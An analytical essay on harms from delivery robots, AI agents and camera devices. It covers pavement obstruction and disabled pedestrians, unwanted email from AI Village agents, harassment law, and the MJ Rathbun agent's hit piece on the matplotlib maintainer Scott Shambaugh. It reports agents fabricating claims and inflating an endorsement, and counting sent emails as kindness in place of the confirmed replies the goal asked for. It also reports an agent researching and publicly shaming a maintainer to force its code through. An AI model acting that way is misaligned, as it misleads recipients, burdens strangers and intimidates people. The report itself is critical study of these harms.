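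Replacing car deliveries with robots could save lives, because a slow robot is much less likely than a car to kill someone. Even a modest cut in car trips might be worth a lot of short delays on the pavement. But Kashani goes too far in GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026) when he says that every robot trip means one less car trip. Serve estimates that cars handle about 90% of these deliveries, so some robots presumably replace a bicycle or a courier on foot. The robots also move some traffic from the road to the pavement.

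### Two broken shelters and a crowded pavement

On 22 March 2026 a Serve robot drove through the glass of a bus shelter in West Town. Two days later a Coco robot did the same at another shelter, on the North Side. Nobody was hurt, according to the OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Property Damage in Chicago* (2026), and the companies took responsibility for the repairs. Coco said it was the first such crash in more than a million miles of deliveries.

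The causes of these collisions are also relevant to obstruction. Kashani said that three sensors on the Serve robot failed at once, and the company then made its robots slow down near shelters. Coco blamed dull light and a remote operator who had decided to steer round a shelter post by going through the shelter, and it gave its operators more training. Human supervision will therefore not prevent every navigation error, because a person watching through a camera can also misjudge the pavement.

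Mayor Brandon Johnson defended the pilot as a way to learn what works and what needs improving.

The Coco robots clustered on 31 August in Lincoln Park, where residents complained of traffic jams on the pavements, according to CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026). Coco said that it cleared the robots "within minutes", fixed the routing problem and added safeguards, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026). If so, the delay was short and the error should not recur. Remote monitoring didn't prevent the cluster, but it may have helped Coco clear it quickly.

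As of early December 2026, the council does not appear to have voted on whether the pilot should continue beyond May 2027. Meanwhile, Serve has just expanded to Greater Grand Crossing, Chatham and West Chesterfield, three South Side neighbourhoods with more than 48,000 residents, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026). As of February, neither company had served the South Side. Elsewhere, the council in Glendale, California, voted 3-2 for a moratorium while it learned more about the robots' effects, according to Restaurant Business' *California city presses pause on food delivery robots*, and Toronto banned them from pavements and bike lanes in 2021.

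### Disabled pedestrians

In October 2019 a student who uses a wheelchair tweeted that a Starship robot had partly blocked a kerb ramp near the University of Pittsburgh as she was trying to cross a road. Axios reports that the university paused its tests of the robots. A half-blocked ramp may be unusable for someone in a wheelchair, and being unable to leave the road is dangerous even if the traffic happens to stop. Some people online nonetheless told her that she was whining, since no car had hit her.

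The second case is on video. On 12 September 2025, Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy, was riding his mobility scooter in West Hollywood, California, when a Serve robot repeatedly moved into his path. He accelerated to get round it, but it stopped suddenly and he ran into it. He said his scooter had been malfunctioning since, according to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy*.

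Some viewers accused Chaney of staging the collision, and he received death threats, but Serve's explanation largely supports him. The company said that a system designed to predict where pedestrians were going and give way to them had "instead caused the robot to impede their way". The robot then sensed a person nearby and came to a full stop, which Serve treats as the fail-safe state, but stopping helped cause the collision. The robot was not cutting Chaney off on purpose, but it felt that way to him, and he had no way of knowing what it would do next.

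Two incidents can't show how common such encounters are. For a wider view, researchers interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities, most of them wheelchair users, by video call after showing them a film of a delivery robot and pictures of various designs. They also interviewed eight people who build or study robots, then held four workshops, each pairing a disabled participant with a roboticist to design a better machine.

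All 15 participants worried about competing with robots for space. Ten said that if a robot did not make way, they might have to do things like back up, leave the pavement, cross grass or take another route. One said that a wheelchair can sink into wet grass. Even a robot that stops can be a problem, because turning a manual wheelchair to get round it takes effort and careful steering. When the researchers showed a picture of several robots together, 14 of the 15 reacted badly. Two said they would hesitate to go through the gaps between the robots because they couldn't judge the space or predict what the robots would do.

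They also couldn't ask a robot to move, as they might ask a person, and many wanted a voice command or a button for this. Still, 12 of the 15 were interested in using delivery robots themselves.

The study is better at explaining why robots are a problem than at measuring the problem. The sample was small and fairly young, with an average age of 32, and participants were mostly responding to pictures and imagined situations. The interviews with roboticists help to explain why companies may overlook the issue. One engineer said that the company ranked possible features partly by how many people they would affect, which pushed accessibility down the list. Start-ups also tended to put it off for lack of money. Ranking by numbers makes sense if everyone suffers about equally from a blocked pavement, but here a small group suffers much more than the rest. (Whether it is also worse for harm to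 keep falling on the same people is a further question.)

### Can public space absorb the delays?

Brown and colleagues found that the airport robots mostly caused brief delays, and that public space is robust because people are used to small disruptions and know how to work round them. But they warn that the frustrations add up, and that the inconvenience could become a real blockage if robots become more common.

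There is fairly good evidence that delays are brief, at least for most travellers. The researchers did not measure an average delay, and they chose clips partly to show the robots' difficulties. That choice should, if anything, have made the robots look worse than usual, yet people in the clips generally walked round them and carried on. Coco's account of the Lincoln Park cluster fits this pattern.

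Some of the robustness came from the staff, however. When passengers from an arriving plane surrounded a robot at a gate, the cleaning supervisor had to drive it away by hand. The cleaners also preferred to run the robots at night, when the gates were quieter. A delivery robot has no supervisor walking beside it and is busiest at dinner time, when the pavements may be busy too. We can also learn little from the airport clips about people who cannot easily step aside, such as the student in Pittsburgh, who was blocked where most other pedestrians could have got past.

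The warning about the future is harder to test. *Policy Options*, a Canadian magazine, reports that controlled studies have found that robots can impede pedestrian flow in crowded places, and it expects wider use to turn occasional incidents into a broader problem. The companies need wider use. *Robots Among Us*, a study of community attitudes to delivery robots, argues that the robots will bring significant economic, environmental and social benefits only at scale, which means many robots on the pavement. The promised cut in car traffic therefore depends on the crowding that Brown and colleagues worry about.

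Obstruction might also grow faster than the number of robots, because robots can get in each other's way. If twice as many robots use a street, a pedestrian will meet about twice as many of them, but the number of possible pairs of robots rises much faster, from one pair with two robots to 45 pairs with ten. Two robots that each stop for the other could hold up everyone behind them.

This outcome isn't inevitable. Companies can space their robots out, and because the robots share software, a correction can reach the whole fleet as easily as an error can. Cities can limit the number of robots on a street or keep them off the narrowest ones. Chicago's experience so far doesn't show whether it will happen, because 100 robots are very few for a city of its size and complaints rose along with publicity. Serve's move to the South Side gives the city a chance to learn more by counting, as the fleet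 grows, how many people on the same streets have to stop or leave the pavement. It could count wheelchair users separately so that the average doesn't hide them.

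## Pestering and harassment by AI agents

Unlike delivery robots, which take up space on the pavement, AI agents mostly take up people's attention. At Christmas 2025 a group of agents pestered well-known programmers with thank-you notes, and some of the programmers told them to stop. Almost seven weeks later another agent published an attack on a volunteer who had turned down its code. This was closer to harassment, which can be a crime.

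### Target, repetition and effect

One can usually tell pestering from harassment by asking whom the sender was targeting, how often the contact happened and how it affected the person.

AI agents can personalise every message, which makes it easy to misjudge whether a message is aimed at a particular person. An email that praises a journalist's last three articles looks as if it is aimed at that journalist. But if another journalist would have suited the sender just as well, the sender has not singled anyone out, whereas a harasser wants to reach a specific person.

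Repetition matters most after the person has objected. A second email to someone who didn't answer the first is a nuisance, but a tenth email to someone who has asked the sender to stop is hard to explain as an innocent mistake. The effect on the recipient is the hardest of the three to predict, because a message that one person deletes without thinking may frighten another.

### What a harassment law requires

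The UK's *Protection from Harassment Act 1997* has similar elements. In England and Wales, it prohibits a "course of conduct" that harasses another person and that the person responsible knows, or ought to know, is harassment. If there is one victim, the conduct must occur on at least two occasions. Speech counts as conduct, and harassment includes causing alarm or distress. The basic offence carries up to six months in prison, and the victim can also sue for anxiety and financial loss.

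The conduct also has to be serious. In the UK Supreme Court case *Hayes v Willoughby* (2013), Lord Sumption described harassment as a "persistent and deliberate course of unreasonable and oppressive conduct" targeted at another person. Conduct that is merely "unattractive, even unreasonable" is not enough, so most pestering does not qualify.

Michael Willoughby spent years accusing a businessman, Timothy Hayes, of fraud. He exchanged about 400 communications with a single public office and kept writing long after investigators had found nothing. He never sent the accusations to Hayes, but this was no defence, because he knew that they would reach Hayes and distress him. An AI agent that publishes attacks on someone could therefore be part of a campaign of harassment without contacting that person.

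The agent itself can't break this law, because the Act applies to "a person" and software is not a person in English law. The practical question is whether an operator can be liable for harassment they did not intend and perhaps did not know about. The Act doesn't require proof of intention (Brightmine, *The Protection from Harassment Act 1997*). It is enough that a reasonable person with the same information would have thought the conduct was harassment.

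The closest precedent is Lisa Ferguson's dispute with British Gas. After she switched to another supplier, the company kept sending her bills for eight months, along with threats to cut off her gas, take her to court and report her to credit agencies. She wrote and phoned repeatedly, and staff told her that the matter was settled, but the letters kept coming. British Gas argued that she should have taken them less seriously because a computer had generated them. Lord Justice Jacob rejected this argument, replying that "real people are responsible for programming and entering material into the computer", according to Pinsent Masons' *Debt collection can be harassment*.

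The court also noted that the Act has no defence for "accidental" harassment, and that a company must apparently be treated as knowing what its employees know (5RB's *Ferguson v British Gas Trading Ltd* (2009)). These views were partly provisional, because the judges were only deciding whether Ferguson's claim could go ahead. British Gas then settled.

The ruling counts against an operator who blames the software, but a case about an agent could differ from Ferguson's in two ways. First, British Gas meant to send threatening letters to people who owed it money and was wrong about who did, whereas an agent's operator may not have meant to threaten anyone. Second, British Gas employees took Ferguson's calls, so somebody in the company knew about her complaint. If an agent also handles the complaints, perhaps nobody at the operator knows about them. It would be odd if operators could avoid liability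 by never looking at what their agents do, and the Act's words "ought to know" may prevent that. But the Act refers to what a reasonable person with "the same information" would think, so a court would have to decide whether messages that only the agent had processed count as information the operator had.

### Emails to charities and game journalists

AI Village, a project run by the non-profit Sage, gives a group of AI agents their own computers, email accounts and a group chat, sets them open-ended goals and lets the public watch. According to the project's website, AI Digest, the agents' goal from 20 October 2025 was to reduce global poverty, and from 3 November it was to create a popular daily puzzle game.

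For both goals, the agents decided to promote what they had built. In two weeks, four agents running on Anthropic's Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists. Most of the emails contained factual errors or fabrications, according to AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. Those few dozen are the relevant measure of pestering, although people sometimes cite 300 as the number sent.

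The agents exaggerated one false claim further as they repeated it. They had built a tool to check whether people were eligible for benefits, and the charity Heifer International declined in replies to two of them. But one agent told the others that Heifer had "validated" the tool. Later emails to other charities described Heifer as finding it valuable, then as having adopted it, and eventually as deploying it around the world. The agents also sent the journalists made-up teacher testimonials and player numbers. However, an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote seven emails, all of them truthful.

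The programmer and blogger Simon Willison argues in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (2025) that the real problem is letting agents send unsolicited email to strangers without human review, rather than the errors in the emails. He is right that a truthful email also takes time to read. But the errors added a separate harm, because a charity that believed the emails might have wasted hours on the tool, and the emails presented Heifer as endorsing something it had turned down.

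### How a kind goal produced unwanted email

On 22 December 2025 Sage gave its ten agents the holiday goal of doing as many "random acts of kindness" as they could by the end of the week. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) includes the full instructions and a possibly inaccurate summary of the week by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

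The rule about confirmation could have prevented most of the trouble if the agents had followed it. Instead, they counted the emails they sent, using a procedure they called "Law M" to check that each one had appeared in the Sent folder. By Christmas Day they had recorded 157 acts of kindness. The summary mentions one confirmed positive response, from a woman with a chair-caning business. If the agents had applied the rule, they would have counted about one act of kindness and might have reconsidered using email.

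The rule also had a flaw, because asking people to confirm that they appreciate a message gives them another task. One agent thanked the Carpentries, a non-profit that teaches computing skills to researchers, and added "No reply needed". This was considerate, but it made the agent less likely to find out whether the email was welcome.

Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language, got his email on Christmas Day. Willison reconstructed what happened from the project's logs. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 was trying to thank Pike but needed his email address. Adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, where many programmers share their work, reveals the author's email address, and the agent found Pike's this way. About six minutes after reporting that it had the address, the agent had sent him six paragraphs of thanks and was starting to look for the next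 recipient.

Pike publicly posted an obscene reply and wrote, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry." His complaint was partly about the AI industry's waste and its effects on society, so the email seems to have triggered anger he already felt. Others were calmer. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, replied only "Stop," and the developer Dan Abramov asked the agent to tell the whole village that spamming people is not a kindness.

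The goal rewarded quantity, and thank-you emails were the easiest kind of kindness to produce in quantity. The goal was not hostile, and the agents do not seem to have misunderstood what kindness means in general. They could see that each email had been sent, but not that it annoyed the people who opened it. They could have learned something from the fact that almost nobody replied, but they kept sending emails.

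Willison also argues that thanks from an AI system can't feel meaningful. That may be too strong, since the chair caner replied warmly, but thanks usually matter more when the person giving them has gone to some trouble.

On 26 December Adam Binksmith, one of AI Village's creators, changed the agents' prompt to tell them not to send unsolicited emails. When the agents turned to contributing code instead, he ruled out unrequested contributions and comments on GitHub too. Binksmith told Willison that the project should probably have changed the prompt earlier, when the agents began writing to charities. Willison first thought it would be better to remove the agents' email accounts, but then realised that an agent with a web browser could open a new one elsewhere.

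According to Hawking, in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'*, Binksmith thought the emails had wasted very little time and defended the experiment as a way to learn how agents pursue open-ended goals. He has a point about the time. If 157 people each spent one minute (an invented figure) on an email, the total would be less than three hours. But those people had not agreed to take part in the experiment, and the total would be much larger if thousands of other operators did the same.

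### Cheap to send, costly to read

Unwanted email is a standard example of an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. In *The Economics of Spam* (2012), Justin Rao and David Reiley estimated that spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, about a hundred times the $200 million or so that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in worldwide. These figures are old and describe mass advertising for things like pills and fake watches, so we can't use them to estimate what agents cost today. But the reason for the imbalance still applies, because sending another message costs almost nothing and reading it takes time.

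Writing a thoughtful, personal email to a stranger used to take perhaps half an hour. That limited how many such emails people sent, and it gave recipients a reason to read them, since the sender had evidently made an effort. An AI agent can now write hundreds of emails that look just as thoughtful.

In *Laying it on thick* (2026), the novelist Robin Sloan reports a sharp increase in promotional emails that seem to come from people asking an AI to find 500 writers or YouTubers and send each of them a customised message. The emails flatter him by linking the sender's project to obscure parts of his own work. Sloan finds this worse than ordinary mass advertising because it is dishonest, and he worries that it will make it harder for sincere people to get their emails read. His evidence is anecdotal, since it comes from one inbox and he infers from the style that an AI wrote the emails. But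 his worry is plausible. If people stop reading emails from strangers, that harms anyone who has a good reason to write to one, and a count of minutes spent deleting emails would not include that harm.

Volunteers who maintain open-source software have the same problem, but it takes up more of their time. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, and a maintainer then has to decide whether to accept it. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In March 2026 he said that the amount of "slop", or careless AI-generated material, had grown at least severalfold (Weiss, 2026, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*). Most of it still came from people using AI tools, and agents contributing on their own were new.

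That is one maintainer's estimate, but it is easy to see why the burden is heavier than with email. People can delete an unwanted email after reading one line, but a maintainer who skims a code change may let in a bug that affects everyone who uses the library. Shambaugh also said that AI helps the matplotlib team work faster, so maintainers may not be worse off overall. However, that benefit depends on an expert guiding the tool, and maintainers receive the slop whether or not they use AI themselves.

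### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents, and had its own GitHub account and blog. In three places, the change replaced one way of combining arrays of numbers with a faster one. The agent measured a 36% speed-up, from about 21 to 13 microseconds. It wrote that the replacement is safe only if the arrays have matching dimensions, which a maintainer would have to check.

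Shambaugh closed the proposal, explaining that the task was meant for human contributors. The project had labelled it a "good first issue", a label projects generally use for simple tasks that can help newcomers learn. The agent then searched Shambaugh's past contributions and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice, and of hypocrisy because the project had accepted a 25% speed-up from him. It linked to the post under the closed proposal, writing "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

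A second post the same day, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), described all this as a "counterattack". The lessons it listed included "Research is weaponizable", and the next steps included watching whether Shambaugh responded or "doubles down". The agent later published an apology, but the original attack stayed online.

The agent's complaint has some merit, since a faster library helps its users no matter who wrote the code. About a quarter of the people who commented on the dispute sided with the agent, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. But a maintainer can reasonably decide that a small speed-up matters less than giving a beginner something to practise on. Even if Shambaugh had been wrong, that would not have justified the agent digging through his history to shame him into changing his mind.

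The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. Shambaugh published the operator's account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on his blog, The Shamblog. The operator said they had given the agent very little guidance, mostly in messages of five to ten words. When it reported comments on its work, they usually told it to respond without asking them first. They said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before it appeared. When the agent reported the negative reaction, they told it, "you should act more professional".

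They also published the plain-English file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to "stand down" if it was right, and not to be an "asshole". Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. He found no sign of the elaborate tricks that people often have to use to get round an AI's safety training when they want it to misbehave.

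For another six days after the attack, the agent kept proposing changes to other projects and blogging about its experiences. The operator did not explain why they had left it running. Shambaugh suspects they were too interested in the experiment to stop it.

### How autonomous was it?

Almost everything known about the operator's role comes from the operator, who is anonymous and has a reason to play it down. Willison (2026), in a post also called *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do on its own, but said a person could also trivially prompt an agent to do it while staying in full control.

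Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent, only a person pretending to be one. These are one man's judgements, and he was the target, but he sets out the evidence on each side.

An earlier post on The Shamblog showed that the agent was active on GitHub for 59 hours without a break, and that the attack appeared eight hours in. This is good evidence against a single person posing as an agent. It is weaker evidence that nobody ordered the attack, because the research and writing took only an hour or two. Shambaugh accepted in his interview with Weiss that somebody could have been steering the agent part of the time.

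Other details add a little support for the view that the agent acted on its own. The attack reads like AI writing, while the operator's own statement rambles and has spelling mistakes. The agent also apologised and did not attack anyone else, which would be strange if someone were using it to cause trouble. But the operator could have made up the personality file, and there are no logs of their conversations with the agent. So 75% seems reasonable, but it leaves a real chance that a person told the agent to do it.

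Even if the agent did act alone, it isn't clear who wrote the words that prompted its behavior. The personality file contained an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator did not know when the line about not standing down had appeared. Some lines contain mistakes that suggest a human author, and others read like AI writing. Shambaugh thinks a human and an AI both contributed.

He also thinks that the answer makes little difference to the public, since it is now easy to attack someone by name whether a person or a program makes the decision. It would matter more to a court, because an attack ordered by the operator was deliberate. If the operator did not order it, a claimant would have to show that the operator should have known what might happen, and the file's ordinary contents would make that harder. Threats in the file would have been a clear warning, but many people might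 give an agent strong opinions without expecting it to attack a stranger.

If English law applied, the agent's two posts and a comment about Shambaugh could count as more than one occasion, although a court might treat a couple of hours' activity as a single incident. The bigger obstacle is the effect on Shambaugh, who told Weiss that he was "never fearful at all" and that the attack did not bother him personally. He was more worried that other people would read and believe it. He knew from the start that the author was probably an agent, so he did not have to wonder whether an angry stranger might turn up at his door. The same post could have terrified someone who knew less about AI.

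The legal case therefore looks weak, but "harassment" is still a fair word for what happened. The agent singled out one man, researched him and tried to damage his reputation to get its way. That is conduct meant to intimidate or degrade, even if he was not easily upset.

Any claim would also depend on finding the operator. Shambaugh says this could mean getting a court to order GitHub to reveal an email address, then going to the email provider, and perhaps further. The operator had switched between AI models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. AI Village was much easier to trace, since its emails named the project. But the emails also carried the name "Claude Opus 4.5", and some people blamed Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment.

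### One hostile post, read by thousands

Suppose an agent publishes a single attack on someone and then stops, but thousands of people read it. The 1997 Act probably doesn't cover this, because it requires two occasions if there is one victim, and a new reader is not a new act by the author. But the victim may still experience the attack repeatedly, as colleagues mention the post and it comes up whenever someone searches for their name.

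If there are several victims, the Act can require only one occasion for each, provided the aim is to make somebody do something they don't have to do. An agent that attacked two maintainers once each, to force a project to accept its code, might therefore put its operator at greater legal risk than one that attacked a single maintainer once. The rule was presumably written with campaigns against groups in mind, but it shows that the number of occasions is a rough measure of harm.

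It seems best to call a single post harassment if it is a serious attack on a named person and the author meant it to spread. A rude remark that happens to go viral would not count. Defamation law may be a better remedy in either case, but only if the post contains damaging falsehoods. On his blog, Shambaugh called the attack on him defamatory, but he told Weiss a few weeks later that he did not think it was libellous, because the untrue parts were not very damaging.

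### A thousand polite emails to one person

If a thousand agents working for a thousand unconnected operators each send the same person one polite email, and each email takes twenty seconds to read and delete, the recipient loses more than five and a half hours. They may feel besieged, but nobody has harassed them, because each operator contacted them only once and had no reason to think that a single polite email would cause distress.

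The answer changes if the operators are working together. Under the Act, a person who helps or encourages someone else's conduct can be responsible for it as if it were their own, so a group that agreed to flood someone's inbox could not avoid responsibility by sending one email each. The case against one operator running a thousand agents under different names would be even stronger, because all the emails would be that operator's own conduct.

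The uncoordinated flood is plausible because agents with similar goals are likely to think of the same people. Although AI Village had told its agents to spread out, on Christmas Eve one of them emailed Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, and Brendan Eich, who created JavaScript, and the next day another was considering both men for its own thank-you notes. Since this overlap occurred between two agents in the same group chat, it will probably also occur among a thousand that can't see each other's work.

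Rules about individual senders can't do much about this kind of pestering, because each operator could truthfully say that their one email did almost no harm. An effective remedy would have to reduce the total number of emails, perhaps by charging for each one or by letting people refuse all mail from agents at once.

### A robot that said "I love you, too"

The last case involves a physical robot and is one of six first-hand accounts of failed conversations in Axelsson, Reimann and colleagues (2025), *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!*. Before a university panel discussion on AI, one of the speakers greeted a robot that normally worked in a technology museum and asked what it could do. The room was noisy. The robot, which used a large language model to produce its answers, replied, "I love you, too". The speaker laughed it off but later reflected that the same words from the programmer,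 who was standing beside them, could have counted as harassment.

The robot's reply was not harassment by its operator, at least under the 1997 Act, because it happened once and nobody could have expected it. It was hardly pestering, since the speaker had started the conversation. The "too" suggests that the robot had misheard the greeting as a declaration of love and answered it. The same words from the programmer would have been worse, because the speaker would have learned something about what the programmer wanted, and perhaps about what might happen next.

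But the speaker could not have known at the time why the robot had said it, and Axelsson and colleagues point out that it is also unclear who would be to blame. A robot with scripted answers can mishear people too, but somebody has written each of its replies, whereas a language model may give a visitor a reply that nobody has considered. The museum could reasonably use that as an excuse the first time. But if it heard about the remark and did not change the robot, and the robot then kept declaring its love to a visitor who had asked it to stop, the museum would be in much the same position as British Gas.

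## Covert surveillance: machines that record the people around them

A delivery robot needs cameras to avoid running into people, so it films nearly everyone it passes. Few of them will find out whether the company kept the video or gave it to somebody else. Unlike a blocked pavement or an unwanted email, covert surveillance can affect people who don't notice it and so never complain.

### Sensing, keeping and passing on

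The privacy risks of a machine's camera images depend on whether the company operating it discards, keeps or shares them. A robot that used an image to steer round a pedestrian and immediately discarded it would raise few privacy concerns. If the company keeps the video for a month, an employee might watch it or a hacker might steal it. If the company gives a copy to the police or an AI developer, it no longer controls what happens to that copy.

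In the two Chicago lawsuits against Coco and Serve, the plaintiffs, one customer of each service, allege that the robots scanned their faces and hands as they collected their food, Oberoi reports in *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies*. They accuse the companies of keeping the data to train AI and sharing it with others. The Coco plaintiff names OpenAI as a recipient, and the Serve plaintiff alleges that the company licenses video and laser-sensor data to third parties.

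Both companies deny the allegations. Coco says it has never collected biometric data in Chicago and so can't have shared any. Serve says its systems are not designed to identify people. Serve's denial is narrower than Coco's, because a company could license video of a street without identifying anyone in it.

According to the complaints, the robots also scan the faces, hands and bodies of people on the pavement. A delivery robot's surveillance can be covert even when the robot is in plain view with a flag on top, because pedestrians who see the camera can't tell whether the company stores the video, how long it keeps it or who has a copy. With a shop's security camera, people can at least find out where it is and ask the shop about the video.

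### Robot footage and the police

In February 2023 two men tried to steal a Serve delivery robot in Hollywood, and they were later convicted. Serve emailed its video to the Los Angeles police in March and uploaded footage in July after a subpoena. 404 Media's *Food Delivery Robots Are Feeding Camera Footage to the LAPD*, based on emails obtained through a records request, describes the March email as proactive, but Serve says the police asked for the video.

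Serve Robotics gave the Los Angeles police footage of men trying to steal one of its robots. This is a weak example of surveillance, because theft victims often give the police their footage. The police department said it receives video only when the robot company is the victim of a crime (Quintana, 2023, *Serve Robotics Gave Footage to LAPD After Attempted “Bot-Napping”*). A detective on the case told 404 Media that nobody could have identified the men without the video.

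But the police were describing only what had happened so far, and they could ask for more later. Serve's privacy policy at the time, from 2021, was written for customers. It let the company share information with the police if it thought this necessary to protect itself, the people it dealt with or the public, which covers far more than stolen robots. Chris Gilliard, who studies surveillance, wondered what Serve would do if the police asked it to watch a particular area. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, had published a principle against using the robots for surveillance. However, while the company said it routinely deleted video unless there were safety or security concerns, it did not say how long it normally kept it.

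Deleting all footage immediately would not suit bystanders. Serve and Coco told CBS News Chicago that they review video when somebody reports a safety problem. A man said he needed stitches after tripping over a Serve robot. The company disputes his account, and he might need the video to prove his case. A company could keep footage for a short, published period, and longer only after an incident.

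### Patrol robots and people who live outside

Food delivery robots record people as a by-product of their work, but recording is a large part of a security robot's purpose. In 2017 the San Francisco SPCA, an animal charity, used a security robot on the pavements around its building, where homeless people had been camping. The charity said it wanted to reduce crime, while critics accused it of trying to drive the campers away. The city objected that the robot had no permit to use the pavement, and the charity withdrew it.

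A patrol robot is especially intrusive for people who live outside. Most people can go home and close the door, but someone in a tent has to sleep, eat and talk to friends within range of the camera. Even if the robot records only what a passer-by could see, it returns every few minutes all night.

In *Police Robots Are Not a Selfie Opportunity, They're a Privacy Disaster*, published by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Guariglia (2021) warned of a "robot snitch" that makes decisions about the people it sees. If such a robot treats an innocent person as suspicious, it could bring the police to them.

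Security robots have not spread as delivery robots have. The news site Proof News counted at least 21 security robot systems in the United States over the past decade, according to NPR's *The rise and fall of AI-assisted robot guards and cops* (2026). But some places are still adopting them. In July 2026 robots began working with the police in DeKalb County, Georgia, where officers can access them through the department's crime centre once someone has notified the police, according to 95.5 WSB's *Robots join DeKalb County police in crime-fighting efforts* (2026). The DeKalb case has no known link to homelessness, but it differs from Serve's in how the police get access. Serve's staff had to decide to send a file, which gave the company a chance to refuse. With direct access, the main protection is the rule about when officers may connect, so it matters who checks that they follow it.

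Delivery companies may also want homeless people to move. In an email to the Los Angeles police about an attempted break-in, Serve complained that encampments were blocking the full width of the pavement outside its office. Serve's robots film the pavements, and the emails show that the company sought a close relationship with the police, but they do not show it using robot footage against the people in the tents.

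### Camera glasses

Smart glasses look like ordinary glasses but contain a camera, microphones and often an AI assistant that can answer questions about what the wearer sees. They make recording much harder to notice, although they are not robots and a person decides when to record. EssilorLuxottica, which makes Meta's glasses, reported selling more than 7 million pairs in 2025 (Collins, 2026, *Your Glasses Shouldn't Be Able to Dox Me*).

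The Independent reports that a man asked a woman called Oonagh for her number after she had been sunbathing in Brighton, and she said no. A few weeks later, somebody sent her a TikTok video of the conversation, filmed from his point of view. It had about a million views and hundreds of comments, many of them abusive or sexually explicit. She said it made her "afraid to go out in public".

Other women have had similar experiences. One in London found a video of herself with 40,000 views, and the man who posted it refused to delete it unless she paid him for his "time and effort", according to IBTimes UK's *Woman Alleges Man Secretly Filmed Her With Smart Glasses During Flirty Encounter*. Another received many phone calls because a video of her included her number, 404 Media reports. Researchers at the University of Sydney (2026) are analysing hundreds of videos linked to pick-up artists, some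 of which show women at work or at the gym. The videos are good evidence that the practice is widespread, but they can't be used to estimate what share of wearers do it, because the researchers started from videos that men had chosen to post. Prosecutors in Paris are investigating complaints about men who made money from such videos, according to Tech Times UK's *'Like He Had Betrayed My Confidence'* (2026).

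Meta's glasses have a small white light that blinks during recording. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports a survey by the German campaign group HateAid. In it, 61% of adults did not correctly recognise the light as a recording signal, and 65% could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones. HateAid wants a sales ban, so it is not a neutral source, but the results are plausible. The Good Law Project, another campaign group, points out that a wearer can also cover the light with tape or a sticker.

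Even the wearer may not know who will see a recording. Some recordings have been used to train AI, which exposed workers to graphic content, according to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta's AI Smart Glasses Spark Privacy Violations and Legal Action* (2026).

### What the law protects

American law gives people little protection from cameras in public places, largely because anyone standing there could have seen the same thing. The rules on sound are often stricter. Federal law generally lets people secretly record a conversation they are taking part in, but some states, including California, require everyone's consent if the conversation is confidential. Smart glasses and robots can also record conversations between strangers, perhaps without anyone's consent.

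The customers sued in Illinois because it has a special law on biometric data. Companies there must give written notice and get written consent before they collect scans of someone's face or hand geometry. A robot can hardly get written consent from everyone it passes, so if the courts decided that its sensors collect such scans on the pavement, the company would probably have to change what the sensors record. Damages are $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, so even a small fleet could become very expensive.

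The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers recordings of identifiable people, even in public, but exempts purely personal or household activity. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection regulators, applies this to wearers in its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026). Someone who sends a video only to a friend is exempt, but someone who posts it publicly has legal duties to the people in it. Companies that process the data have their own duties, which they can't pass on to the wearer. A delivery company can't claim the household exemption, so the GDPR should also cover identifiable people in video from Coco's robots in Finland.

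These rights are hard to use. Anna-Lena von Hodenberg, who runs HateAid, told Soares that the first hurdle is knowing that someone has filmed you. The rights may also get weaker. The European Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object to AI training on personal data, but in October 2026 the member states backed a version that would let companies sometimes continue despite an objection. Dutch groups have asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's glasses and to stop Meta training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. They expect a ruling by 24 December.

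### Is one recording harmful?

If a robot films a man one morning and the company keeps the video, it is hard to say what he has lost. But with a year of video from every robot on his route, the company could work out when he leaves for work, which clinic he visits and who walks with him. On this view, the harm comes only from combining recordings that are harmless individually, as happens with other small harms. The US Supreme Court accepted something similar in 2018, when it ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week of a phone's past location records.

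Good evidence shows that combining harmless pieces of information can be dangerous. In 2024 two Harvard students used Meta's glasses, a face-recognition search engine and public databases to identify strangers they met. They found names, workplaces, relatives and home addresses, and in several cases confirmed the details by talking to the person. Each source was already available, and a glimpse of a stranger's face reveals very little on its own. The case shows that people can be identified this way, but not how often it happens.

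A single recording can do harm. One short clip, not combined with anything else, was enough to make Oonagh afraid to go out. The argument that single recordings are harmless works better for a robot's video of an ordinary street, which usually nobody will watch.

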